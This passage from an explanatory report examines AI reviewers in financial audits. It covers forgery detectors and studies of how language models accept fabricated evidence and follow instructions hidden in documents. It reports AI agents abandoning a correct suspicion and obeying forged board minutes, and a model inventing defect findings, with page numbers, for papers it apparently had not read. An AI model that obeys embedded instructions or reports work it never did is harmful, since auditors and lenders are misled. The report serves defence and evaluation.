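Even an imperfect detector can help. Suppose a forged statement for the £10 million gets past a human reviewer 90% of the time, as in the earlier example, and a detector independently catches 59.4% of forgeries while wrongly flagging 5% of genuine statements. The chance that a forgery passes, *f*, then falls from 0.9 to about 0.37. A statement that passes both checks has a likelihood ratio of 2.6, which lowers the chance of fraud from 5% to about 2%, compared with 0.5% for the well-controlled confirmation. The 59.4% catch rate may be too high for PDFs, since it comes from photographed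 documents.

### AI models that reason about the content

General AI models can look for contradictions that pixel-based detectors ignore. In *DocShield*, Zeng, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small general model to do this systematically. DocShield first reads the text and recalls what is normal for that kind of document. It then looks for visual oddities and contradictions, weighs the two sets of clues against each other, marks the suspicious text and writes a report. In one example, a baseball card gives a player's batting average as .381, but 135 hits in 480 attempts make .281.

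On a test set the researchers assembled from public collections, DocShield judged 91.4% of the images correctly. The two strongest general models in the comparison, from OpenAI and Google, reached 81.5% and 78.7% without special training. DocShield's F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.81 when the researchers removed the step that looks for contradictions, and to 0.89 when they removed the visual step instead.

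The general models did much better here than GPT-4o did on Wu and colleagues' single-field edits. The prompts and models differed, but the type of forgery probably matters too. A model can work out that a batting average is impossible, but it can't use the same kind of reasoning to detect a wrong telephone number that looks plausible.

DocShield also did well on a collection outside its training data, scoring 91.2%, but those images mostly show text in everyday scenes, such as shop signs. On a set of forged receipts, DocShield scored 98.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.9%, but these results are less informative. According to Zhao and colleagues, every receipt in that set contains altered text, so a program that called everything forged would score 100%. The areas Gemini marked overlapped with the real edits by only 0.2% on average, and DocShield's overlap was 9.1%. General models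 such as Gemini are often bad at giving exact positions for small text, so some of them may have noticed real signs of forgery, but these scores cannot confirm that.

Zeng and colleagues report that DocShield raises false alarms on blurry or cluttered images and misses flawless forgeries whose contents are consistent. The missed forgeries are more serious for an auditor, because a finance director who forges a bank statement can alter the ledger to match. An AI reviewer that finds no contradiction may then treat the forged balance as fact.

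### Identity documents since OnlyFake

Fake identity documents drew attention to this problem before receipts did. In February 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that a website called OnlyFake was selling pictures of fake IDs for $15 and claimed to make them with AI. A reporter used one to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange.

Zhao and colleagues have since tested such forgeries more systematically, using FantasyID, a 2025 collection of invented identity cards in 13 designs and ten languages, some with faces or text that AI tools had replaced. They describe modern forgeries of this kind as visually indistinguishable from genuine documents at normal viewing distance.

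*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* is more reassuring. It found that image generators could reproduce a document's overall look but not its fine material details and security features, and argued that people currently overestimate the risk of AI producing fully authentic-looking documents.

Both descriptions can be right, because they concern different checks. Someone holding a passport can tilt it and feel the paper, and a forensic examiner can study the printing under magnification. OnlyFake's customers needed to get past only online services that accept a single uploaded picture, which shows much less of this detail.

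### Ninety true alarms and 495 false ones

Suppose a lender runs detection software on 10,000 files, 1% of them forged. The software catches 90% of the forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine files, which would be better than most of the results above.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

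Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct. The software still helps, because a flagged file is 15 times as likely as the average file to be forged. But a lender that rejected every flagged applicant would turn away more than five honest people for each forger it stopped. If staff spent ten minutes on each alarm, they would need nearly 100 hours, and they could learn to dismiss alarms because most of the flagged files would be genuine.

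This problem can be easy to miss in published tests because they contain so many forgeries. In Zhang and colleagues' receipt test, about 98% of Claude's alarms were correct. If only 1% of receipts were AI-made and Claude's error rates stayed the same, Claude would raise 97 true alarms and 693 false ones per 10,000 receipts, so only about 12% of its alarms would be correct. Gemini caught fewer fakes, but a larger share of its alarms would be correct, with 81 true and 228 false.

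For half the lender's alarms to be correct, the software would have to flag fewer than 1% of genuine files while still catching 90% of forgeries. Running a second check on the flagged files, with the same error rates as the first and independent mistakes, would leave about 81 forgeries and 25 genuine files flagged. But if blurry scans cause false alarms in both programs, they would tend to flag the same honest customers, so a phone call to the employer or bank would be a more useful second check than another look at the image.

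The value of an alarm also depends on how common forgery is among the files. If 10% of the files were forged, the same software would raise 900 true alarms and 450 false ones, so two thirds of the alarms would be correct. A lender could estimate its own forgery rate by checking a random sample of files with the banks and employers named in them. The sample would have to include files that raised no alarm, and it would have to be large, because only about one in 940 of those files is a forgery in the original example.

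## How language models weigh false but consistent evidence

When a forged bank statement shows no visible trace of editing, an AI reviewer has to judge whether its contents are true. Experiments show that consistent false evidence persuades language models fairly easily. Models also often identify evidence as doubtful but accept it anyway, a separate problem that is probably easier to fix.

### Agreement and origin

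A language model reads its whole input as one stretch of text. It can check thoroughly whether a bank statement and a cash ledger agree, but a forger can make them agree, and the model can't establish from the text alone where they came from. A label such as "received directly from the bank" helps only if the system created it from its own record of how the file arrived, because the company could have forged a label that came with the upload.

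The model can also compare the documents with what it learned in training. This helps it detect a false claim about vaccines, but a private company's bank balance is almost certainly not in the training data. The model can then check little except whether the figure is plausible.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) measured how well models can detect false figures by judging their plausibility. Five models tried to find 346 false figures near the start of a chain of AI agents. The best caught 87.0% and the weakest 51.4%. No checker can recognise a wrong number of a believable size without access to the right one. A forger would deliberately choose believable numbers, so detection rates would probably be lower for forged accounts.

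### The Facade of Truth

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to false claims backed by convincing evidence. They took real news articles on eight subjects and had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 false claims based on them. The claims ranged from the easiest, which contradicted well-known facts, to the hardest, which stayed close to the article but reached a false conclusion by shifting its logic or leaving out context. AI agents then wrote evidence for each claim and revised it until an agent acting as a fact-checker stopped objecting. Human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible.

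Seven models rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The researchers counted Qwen-turbo twice, with its step-by-step reasoning on and off. These are the average scores for the hardest claims:

| Model | No evidence | First-draft evidence | Evidence after three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
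| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning on | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning off | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

Belief rose by 93.0% on average. Percentage changes are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1, but the increase in points was also large. GPT-5 went from clearly below the midpoint to nearly a point above it.

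First-draft evidence made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical, so a crude fabrication can count against the claim it supports. A single round of revision reversed this, raising GPT-5's score to 3.57. The amount of evidence mattered less, since one well-revised item alone raised GPT-5's belief by 85.4%.

Turning on reasoning made Qwen-turbo easier to deceive, raising its scores by 23.1% on average. Wan, Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models are trained to build on the premises they receive, so a coherent set of false premises misleads them more. This explanation seems plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a single model.

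GPT-5 was harder to persuade about health than about sport. Its score on the hardest claims reached 3.21 for health and 4.08 for sport. Its training data may have included more information that contradicted the health claims. If so, it would be even easier to persuade with false evidence about a company's private accounts, which its training data is unlikely to cover.

The evidence also changed what the models recommended. Across 800 requests for advice, such as whether to get vaccinated, GPT-5 changed 29% of its answers after seeing fabricated evidence. In some cases, it switched from recommending waiting for confirmation to recommending immediate action.

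Believing a claim more after seeing evidence for it is not a mistake in itself. The human experts also found most of this evidence credible, and a sensible person who could not check it might have believed the claims more too. The main results cover only false claims, so they don't show whether genuine evidence for true claims raises the models' belief more than fabricated evidence does, which an auditor would want to know. If both kinds raise a model's belief equally, an auditor can't tell from its score which kind it has read.

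The models in this experiment could only score the text they were given. They could not check it by calling the expert quoted in a fabricated report or writing to a bank. The results therefore apply best to an AI reviewer that works only from uploaded files, like the basic five-step system described earlier.

### Asking what the evidence is meant to achieve

*The Facade of Truth* also proposes a defence. Before the main model reads a piece of evidence, a second model describes what the evidence is meant to make the reader believe and how, for example through selective quotation. The system puts that description in front of the evidence as a warning.

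The warnings reduced belief in false claims by 8.4% to 40.9% on average, depending on the models involved. On the hardest claims, GPT-5's score fell from 3.91 to 2.81 when GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, but only to 3.37 when GPT-5 wrote them. GPT-4.1 had also written the fabricated evidence, so it may have been unusually good at recognising its own methods. A company's reviewer would rarely have that advantage. Even 2.81 is well above the 1.94 that GPT-5 gave the same claims with no evidence.

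It is unclear how well this defence would work in an audit, because companies also submit genuine evidence to support their claims. The researchers considered intent easy to recognise partly because GPT-5 classified about 99% of the fabricated evidence as supporting the claim. But a genuine bank statement also supports the claim that the money exists. A warning that appears equally often on genuine and forged statements would make the reviewer more cautious about both without helping it tell them apart. An audit firm would need to test the defence on honest files before relying on it.

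### What convinces a model

Research on this question began with web pages. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Each question came with two real passages, one supporting "yes" and the other "no", and the researchers counted how often the models' answers agreed with each passage.

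Relevance to the question mattered most. Adding a line at the top of a passage saying the text was about the question made the models' answers agree with it considerably more often. Adding scientific references or rewriting the passage in a neutral tone made little difference or reduced agreement, although people tend to find such features persuasive. The models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are now very old. They also could do little to judge sources, because the researchers did not supply the pages' addresses or dates and told the models to use only the text provided.

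In a later study, *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) two conflicting claims about an invented person, building or organisation, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally favoured claims from government agencies over those from newspapers, and claims from newspapers over those from private individuals and social media users.

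This resembles auditors' preference for evidence from independent outsiders, but the models were responding only to the name attached to the information, which a forger chooses. A model that trusts banks more than finance directors will therefore also give more trust to a forged bank letter.

The models initially preferred a government's information to a social media user's, but all 13 switched when they saw the user's information twice. They stayed with the government when two users shared a single copy of the information. The models apparently responded more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. Telling them to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually did not restore their original preferences. Extra training worked better, reducing the effect by up to 79.2% in one small model.

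### Five pages, one guess

An AI reviewer with an invoice, a contract and a customer email needs to check whether they are independent evidence or all depend on one source. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models on a similar skill. In each of 100 invented scenarios, five web pages made the same claim, but their citations all led back to one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing.

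Seven of the models presented the fact as established in 29–96% of the scenarios. The other five (GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models) did so in 0–5%. These five accepted 79–100% of matching cases with independent primary records, so they were not simply rejecting everything.

In a second, harder test, the researchers wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only two citation links, so that the pages traced back to either one origin or two. GPT-5.5 treated the fact as established in 4 of 100 cases with one origin and 93 of 100 with two. The figures were 12 and 71 for o3, and 0 and 50 for Claude Opus 4.8. The other nine models hardly distinguished the two situations, and GPT-4o accepted the fact every time.

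Claude Haiku and Sonnet did well in the first test but accepted 68 and 53 of the one-origin cases, respectively, in the second. In the first test, they were probably reacting to the forum author's admission of guessing, which a forger would leave out. A forger's papers also would not reveal their common author by citing one another, as these pages did. So even GPT-5.5's good result does not show whether it would have noticed that the same people had produced HPS's invoices and customer emails, as the lenders allege.

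### Recognising the better source

Models can also identify the more reliable source but fail to use that information when choosing which claim to support. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) describes an experiment in which two sources disagreed about a fact. One had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which version of the fact it supported. Then they swapped the two records and asked again. A model that always followed the better record would shift its choices by 100 percentage points.

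| Model | Identified the better record | Shift in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points |

The researchers did not mark either choice as correct, because a source with a good record can still be wrong. But the two reports were otherwise the same, so ignoring the records discards the only useful information.

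GPT-6 Sol may weigh some kinds of evidence poorly despite its perfect score. In one test, its choices changed by only 0.7 points depending on whether reports came from separate original records or shared one. GPT-5.4, which had almost ignored the sources' records, changed by 70.2 points. GPT-6 Sol changed by 42.3 points in a simpler version of that test, so the result depends on how the evidence is arranged. An audit firm would need to test its own system on the kind of evidence it reviews.

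Instructions can help some models use the records. Two mid-sized Qwen models shifted by 1.0 and 4.6 points after the swap. When the researchers restated the relevant facts and added a rule for weighing them, the shifts rose to 64.4 and 65.0 points. The same additions barely changed how a smaller Qwen model used the records.

The conflict mostly disappeared when the input included a trusted record of the true answer, and the stronger models then answered correctly about 97–100% of the time. The researchers made sure this record was reliable, but an auditor would have to obtain one from the bank without letting the company tamper with it.

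### Evidence the deceiver cannot reach

Published tests of models that can contact an outside source seem to be rare. In the closest comparison, from computer security, *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) had small open-weight models investigate cyber threats using four detection tools. The models' accuracy fell sharply when the researchers corrupted one tool. Most of the lost accuracy returned when the system checked the tools' output against evidence that the tools could not influence.

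This supports checking evidence from outside the file, although the system designers arranged the independent evidence, so the models did not have to find it. The method also carried over any errors in that evidence. An AI reviewer that checks every balance against a compromised bank mailbox would have the same problem.

### The vending machine and the forged board minutes

The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a less controlled test, in which AI agents could ask people questions. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, and its partner Andon Labs installed a vending machine in a newsroom. An agent called Claudius ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the chat service Slack. After a chaotic first week, Anthropic moved Claudius to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to supervise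 Claudius as chief executive.

Katherine Long, a reporter, then gave Claudius a PDF that supposedly proved the business was a company with a duty to bring fun to the newsroom's staff. She also posted forged minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's authority to approve decisions and temporarily stopped all for-profit sales.

Claudius warned Seymour about "what appear to be fabricated board meeting notes" and described them as an apparent fraud attempt. Seymour told Claudius not to follow any instructions based on the notes without verification from a real board member. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything in the machine became free. The Wall Street Journal mentions no confirmation from any board member.

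Seymour's demand was also flawed because it left Long, who had supplied the minutes, in charge of obtaining the confirmation, a problem Satyam's auditors would recognise. Seymour told Claudius to make Long get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting, but the supposed board members were on the same Slack, so Claudius could have asked them directly.

Anthropic and Andon Labs said Claudius might have unravelled because its context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once, had filled up. As instructions and conversations accumulated, the agent could more easily lose track of its goals and rules. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use.

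Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which covers the wider experiment, puts more weight on the agents' eagerness to please, which it suggests came from their training to be helpful. Claudius had earlier accepted, without evidence, an employee's claim that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Seymour was a weak check on such behaviour, partly because it ran on the same model and shared many of Claudius's blind spots. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

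The newsroom test is one episode with an old model, and the journalists were trying hard to make the agents fail. Nobody had trained or equipped Claudius to review evidence, and Anthropic had added no new defences against manipulation. An audit system would presumably have stricter instructions and shorter conversations. Still, the agents' suspicion was right and their remedy was roughly right, but they gave up both after further discussion.

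The most helpful measure in the wider project was making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before answering a customer. A similar rule might have kept the machine's prices in place until a board member replied.

### Fabricated papers and AI referees

Academic refereeing is closer to auditing than running a shop is, because a referee judges whether a document deserves belief. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent write papers about experiments nobody had done. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, scored the papers. The researchers set two pass marks using 200 real submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that accepted about 32% of papers that year.

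Fabricated papers that claimed extraordinary improvements were the most successful, with 67.0% passing the stricter threshold and 82.0% passing the more lenient one. The experiment excluded embedded instructions, so the papers succeeded through their content and presentation alone.

One of the referees, o3, raised integrity concerns about 26–51% of the papers, depending on how they had been written, but still gave a passing score to 26–52% of those it flagged. The other two referees flagged fewer than one paper in ten, so their pass rates for flagged papers rest on too few cases to establish much.

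Jiang and colleagues then tried making the referees look for fabrication. They used 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, and required each referee to state whether the paper contained fabricated or unsupported material. The share of papers flagged by at least one referee rose from 57.3% to 86.0%, but the share passing the stricter mark also rose, from 28.0% to 44.0%. The published acceptance rates combine real and fabricated papers, so some of the extra passes may have been deserved, but looking for fabrication did not make the referees stricter overall.

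o3 also flagged many real papers. With the added question, it flagged 81.6% of the fabricated papers and 44.9% of the real ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. If a reviewer started with a 5% chance of fraud, a flag would raise that estimate to only about 9%. When o3 had to look for fabrication without writing a review, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers but also 84% of the real ones.

These referees read each paper once and could not run code or ask the authors for data. A referee able to do either could check whether its suspicion was right.

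### Did suspicion change the verdict?

In these cases, suspicion affected the models' verdicts less than it should have. The vending agents dropped their suspicions entirely. The concerns o3 raised as a referee may have had some effect, but many of the papers it flagged still passed.

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested AI agents on questions that they could not answer from the information available. The agents could commit to an answer or decline. Adding fabricated evidence raised the share of commitments by 48 percentage points, but the models' stated probabilities moved only about 3 points further from 50%. In 89% of the cases where they committed, the models reported having almost no ability to predict the answer.

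A simple cut-off applied to the models' own reports separated answerable questions from unknowable ones 83.7% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the models' decisions. The researchers used the best-performing cut-off, which somewhat inflates the first figure. Even so, the reports contained useful doubt that the decisions did not reflect. An audit firm that monitors only its AI reviewer's stated confidence could miss a large change in what the reviewer approves.

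Doubts about a source can also get lost between one step of a system and the next. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about their 100 weakly sourced scenarios, it correctly marked 97 as weak or circular. They then had GPT-4o write a summary of the pages and answer the question from the summary alone. It presented the weakly sourced claim as established in 76 of 100 answers. When the summary came with GPT-4o's own verdict on the source as a separate label, the number fell to 3. In the five-step system for the £10 million, the same thing would happen if a model flagged the bank statement as doubtful at step 4 and a model still drafted a confident working paper at step 5.

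The label must be correct because the later model follows it. With correct labels from Claude Opus, four cheaper models accepted none of 400 weakly sourced claims and all 384 well-supported ones. When a deliberately poor labeller wrongly marked 164 weak claims as independent, they accepted 159 of them. GPT-4o-mini had recognised only 23 of the 100 weak scenarios, so carrying its verdict forward helped much less.

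A stricter approach lets a suspicion block the decision. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes a procedure in which an agent must list its suspicions about any action that would change something before taking it. The agent must then resolve them from evidence, and it can look up more as long as doing so changes nothing. One confirmed suspicion is enough to withhold the action, but suspicions that the agent cannot resolve without seeing the action's effects do not block it. That exception may suit ordinary software tasks, but an auditor with an unresolved doubt about £10 million should withhold approval until someone outside the company has answered it.

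Blocking files would also make false alarms more harmful, and they are already a problem for the lender's detection software. If 50 of 1,000 files were forged, an AI reviewer with o3's error rates from the refereeing test would stop about 41 forged files and 427 honest ones. A firm could accept this only if it had a quick way to clear the honest companies, such as a reliable reply from the bank.

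## Where AI reviewers are weaker than people, and where they are stronger

People also fall for forgeries, as Peregrine's examiners and the three reviewers in the loan-file study did. AI reviewers would be worse than people only if they had extra weaknesses, and they may have a few. A model may follow instructions written inside a document, and a forger can easily practise on the model beforehand. Thousands of copies of a model can make the same mistake, and a model may report on files it never read.

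### Instructions inside the evidence

If an invoice contains a note ordering its immediate approval, a human clerk knows that the note came from the supplier, who has no authority over the clerk. A language model receives the audit firm's instructions and the supplier's invoice as one stretch of text. Developers train models to follow the firm's instructions and treat the invoice only as information, but an instruction embedded in the invoice can sometimes override this training.

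People have a milder version of this weakness. The address Wasendorf printed on forged bank statements was in effect an instruction about where to post the confirmation form, and Peregrine's auditors followed it, but they could at least see it. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) explains that a file can contain text that software extracts for the model but that does not appear on the displayed page, so the partner who signs the audit could open the same PDF and find nothing odd.

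A forged bank statement can show a false balance of £10 million without any instruction to the model. Adding an instruction creates a further danger because it could affect how the model treats other evidence in the same file, such as a genuine reply from the bank.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested embedded instructions in compliance paperwork. Five models turned invented source documents into customs forms, quality reports, chemical hazard summaries and similar records, while added instructions worked against the task. The instructions succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%), and in 57.0% of the trials that placed them in the source document, the part a reviewed party controls.

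That average is a poor guide to current systems, because three of the five models were small, old open-weight ones that were fooled more than 80% of the time. GPT-4o, also old, was fooled in 55.8% of trials, and a Claude Sonnet model (the paper gives its version as both 4.6 and 5) in 10.7%. More worryingly, Claude followed 45% of the instructions to replace a true fact with a false one, though it never followed an instruction to override its task. GPT-4o followed every instruction to replace a fact. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction looks like an ordinary correction, which users often ask for. They measured an attack's success by searching the output for the planted text, so a model that repeated a false figure to warn about it might have counted as fooled.

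### Current success rates

Newer models do much better on tests of whether they can be made to take harmful actions. The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark of 1,804 embedded instructions designed to make AI agents leak private data, destroy files or make payments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that a single attempt against that model succeeded 0.1% of the time, and that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose to publish the comparison and has an obvious interest in it.

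These figures date quickly. In July, the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 (*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, 2026). By September, Anthropic's report on the benchmark covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the same model's rate was 4.8%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the replacement for Fable 5.1 in November.

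Results across a wider range of models are less reassuring. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that embedded instructions compromised 19.6% of test runs on average, as scored by an AI judge. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted instructions typed into a chat better than those arriving through tools and outside content. Evidence reaches a reviewer as outside content. OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

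Claude's 45% in the compliance test seems a better indication of the risk to auditors than Fable's 0.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark, even though the compliance test was a smaller and cruder experiment. That benchmark does not measure whether a model can be deceived about a bank balance. A model may refuse to send money to a stranger because that looks harmful, but writing "agrees to bank statement" in a working paper looks like the job it was asked to do.

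Schneier thinks these attacks are impossible to prevent in the general case, though defenders are getting much better at blocking specific ones. OpenAI has admitted the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. This limit may apply only to models that read commands and evidence as a single stream, but AI reviewers currently use such models.

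### Cleaning the file and checking the output

An audit firm can remove some of the risk before the model reads anything. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes converting every grant application into one standard form, which leaves fewer places to hide text, and scoring each application for signs of embedded instructions. A firm could also compare the text the model would receive with the page a person would see, and stop the file if they differ.

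An embedded instruction is much stronger evidence of dishonesty than a mismatched account number. Honest applicants have several accounts, but they have almost no reason to hide instructions for a lender's AI in their documents. Suppose 5% of dishonest companies hid such instructions, and software mistakenly reported them for one honest company in 10,000. A dishonest company would then be 500 times as likely as an honest one to trigger the alarm, and a single alarm would raise the chance of fraud from 5% to about 96%. Real software might raise more false alarms, since a bank's letter can properly tell the reader that it replaces an earlier one.

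Anthropic uses two further layers. One program inspects incoming text for instructions before the model acts on it, and another blocks dangerous actions afterwards. In browser tests with ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, embedded instructions succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2.64% of attempts without these layers and in none with them. The second layer would probably help an AI reviewer less, because writing a false sentence in a working paper is not obviously dangerous. A firm would need its own equivalent, such as a rule enforced outside the model that no one can mark cash as confirmed until the system has logged the bank's reply.

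A firm could test how vulnerable its AI reviewer still is to instructions embedded in documents by using the method in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), in which AI referees assess the same academic papers with and without such an instruction. Any consistent difference between the two sets of verdicts comes from the instruction.

### Two hundred attempts

An AI reviewer that starts afresh with each upload has no record of earlier attempts, so someone could submit 200 versions of a forged bank statement without raising the suspicion a human auditor would feel long before the last one. If each version has an independent 2% chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one of the 200 is accepted is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

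In an Anthropic test that closely matches this example, an attacking program made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios against Fable 5.1, with the check on incoming text switched on, and 2.05% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 39 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 18 did. For Opus 5 with reasoning on, 0.39% of attempts succeeded. The same calculation gives about 22 scenarios, but the actual number was 11. The successes clustered in scenarios where the system was weak, and all 200 attempts failed in each of the others. Persistence therefore helps an attacker less than it would if every attempt had the same chance, although successes in 18 of 40 scenarios are still a concern.

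A stronger version of the attacking program broke 36 of the 40 scenarios, and 12.80% of its attempts succeeded. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically generous to the attacker, because the program had trained on the same scenarios, whereas a real attacker does not know how the target system is set up and risks detection with every attempt. That objection is fair for a forger who has to practise on the audit firm's own system, but a forger can also practise in private on a public model, and some attacks carry over from one model to another. Anthropic's browser tests used attacks found by testing an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and some still worked on Fable 5.1.

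An audit firm could easily overlook which model is reading its evidence. When one of Anthropic's safety filters stops Fable 5.1 from answering, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Without the check on incoming text, all the successful attacks in both coding tests were against Opus 4.8. A firm that has tested one model should make sure the same model reads its evidence.

Limits on resubmission would help against forgers who simply keep changing a rejected document and submitting it again. The firm could keep every rejected version, show them to the reviewer together, and refer the file to a person after the second or third rejection. These measures would not stop a forger from practicing elsewhere.

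Even a long run of failed attacks leaves some doubt about a system's security. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 that had withstood 6,000 attempts, but he still advised against using such a system where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, but only for attackers like those who tried.

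### Ten reviewers, one blind spot

Suppose each reviewer misses a forgery 70% of the time. If ten people review it independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. Ten copies of one model may all miss it 70% of the time, because whatever fools one copy fools the rest. (Copies do vary a little, since models usually choose their words partly at random.)

The figure of 2.8% is too low for human reviewers, because they share training, checklists and habits. Suppose half of all forgeries contain no sign that reviewers have learned to look for, and each reviewer misses 40% of the other half. Each reviewer still misses 70% overall, but the chance that all ten miss a forgery is now about 50%. Something like this may have happened in the loan-file study, where no reviewer raised a valid concern about any file without mismatched numbers. Adding seven more reviewers with the same habits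 might not have helped much.

Using models from different companies should reduce the overlap in what deceives them, but the evidence on how much is mixed. In Dziemian and colleagues' *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 leading models with embedded instructions. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked on models from several companies and across 21 of the 41 harmful behaviours tested. But 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen, an open-weight model, worked on none of the closed models. The overlap may be larger or smaller for ordinary forgeries, which don't rely on embedded instructions.

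A blind spot in an AI reviewer is more serious when many audits rely on the same model. EY's platform serves 160,000 audits, so a forgery that reliably fools the model behind it could work in any of them, whereas a forger who has fooled one human team has to start again with the next. Using one system also makes missed forgeries easier to find once someone discovers the method, because the firm can update the system and rerun it on every old file, while it could not ask its staff to repeat every audit.

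### Findings about text that was never there

An AI reviewer might also fail under a heavy workload without any outward sign. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (September 2026), Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues report planting defects in published academic papers and asking Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. Each paper had one misspelling, one claim with its meaning reversed and one absurdity, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain".

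| Run | Papers per batch | Planted defects | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single papers | 1 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| Small batches | 3 and 7 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Large run (48 papers) | 8 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the large run, Gemini reported no difficulty. It returned tables of defects that did not exist, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", complete with page numbers and quotations. It had apparently inferred what kind of answer the researchers were looking for and generated more of the same.

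Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to batch size, but their figures make this doubtful. The large run had six batches of eight papers, and Gemini had found 15 of 21 defects in a batch of seven. One extra paper is unlikely to have made so much difference. The researchers supplied the papers as web links, and they acknowledge that Gemini may have failed to open them and answered anyway. They also used the free version of a single model, now about a year old, and ran each test once. The study is weak evidence that AI reviewers tire like people, but it shows a model producing a convincing report on documents it had probably not read.

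Software can easily catch invented findings by searching the document for each quotation, as the researchers recommend. An invented clean result is more dangerous in an audit, and this method can't catch it because "no problems found" contains no quotation to search for. To detect these, a firm could require the model to copy a specified line from every document, or plant a few known defects in each batch and reject the model's review of the whole batch if it misses them. Human reviewers also sign for documents they have not read, and planted defects would catch them too.

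### The case for AI reviewers

The best argument for AI reviewers is that several of the cases described earlier left clues that people could have found but had no time or reason to look for. In the loan-file study, for example, people mostly missed the conflicting numbers. The leaked SOC 2 reports from Delve's customers are a more extreme example. Checking 494 reports for near-copies means comparing 121,771 pairs, which nobody would do by hand but software can do easily, provided the reviewer has the reports.

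AI reviewers also give the five hundredth invoice the same attention as the first if each one gets a fresh session. In a single long session, a model can lose track of its rules. Anthropic and Andon Labs suspected that this happened to the newsroom vending agent.

Accounting Today's opinion piece *Auditing in the age of AI fakes* warns that audits would become unworkable if every digital file needed deep validation. It recommends using analytics to scan whole ledgers and direct attention to the riskiest 2–5%. An AI reviewer could also read the other 95–98%, where a forger who had learned to look ordinary would be hiding. But reading more files does not by itself bring in evidence from outside the company, so the AI saves effort on the least demanding part of the work.

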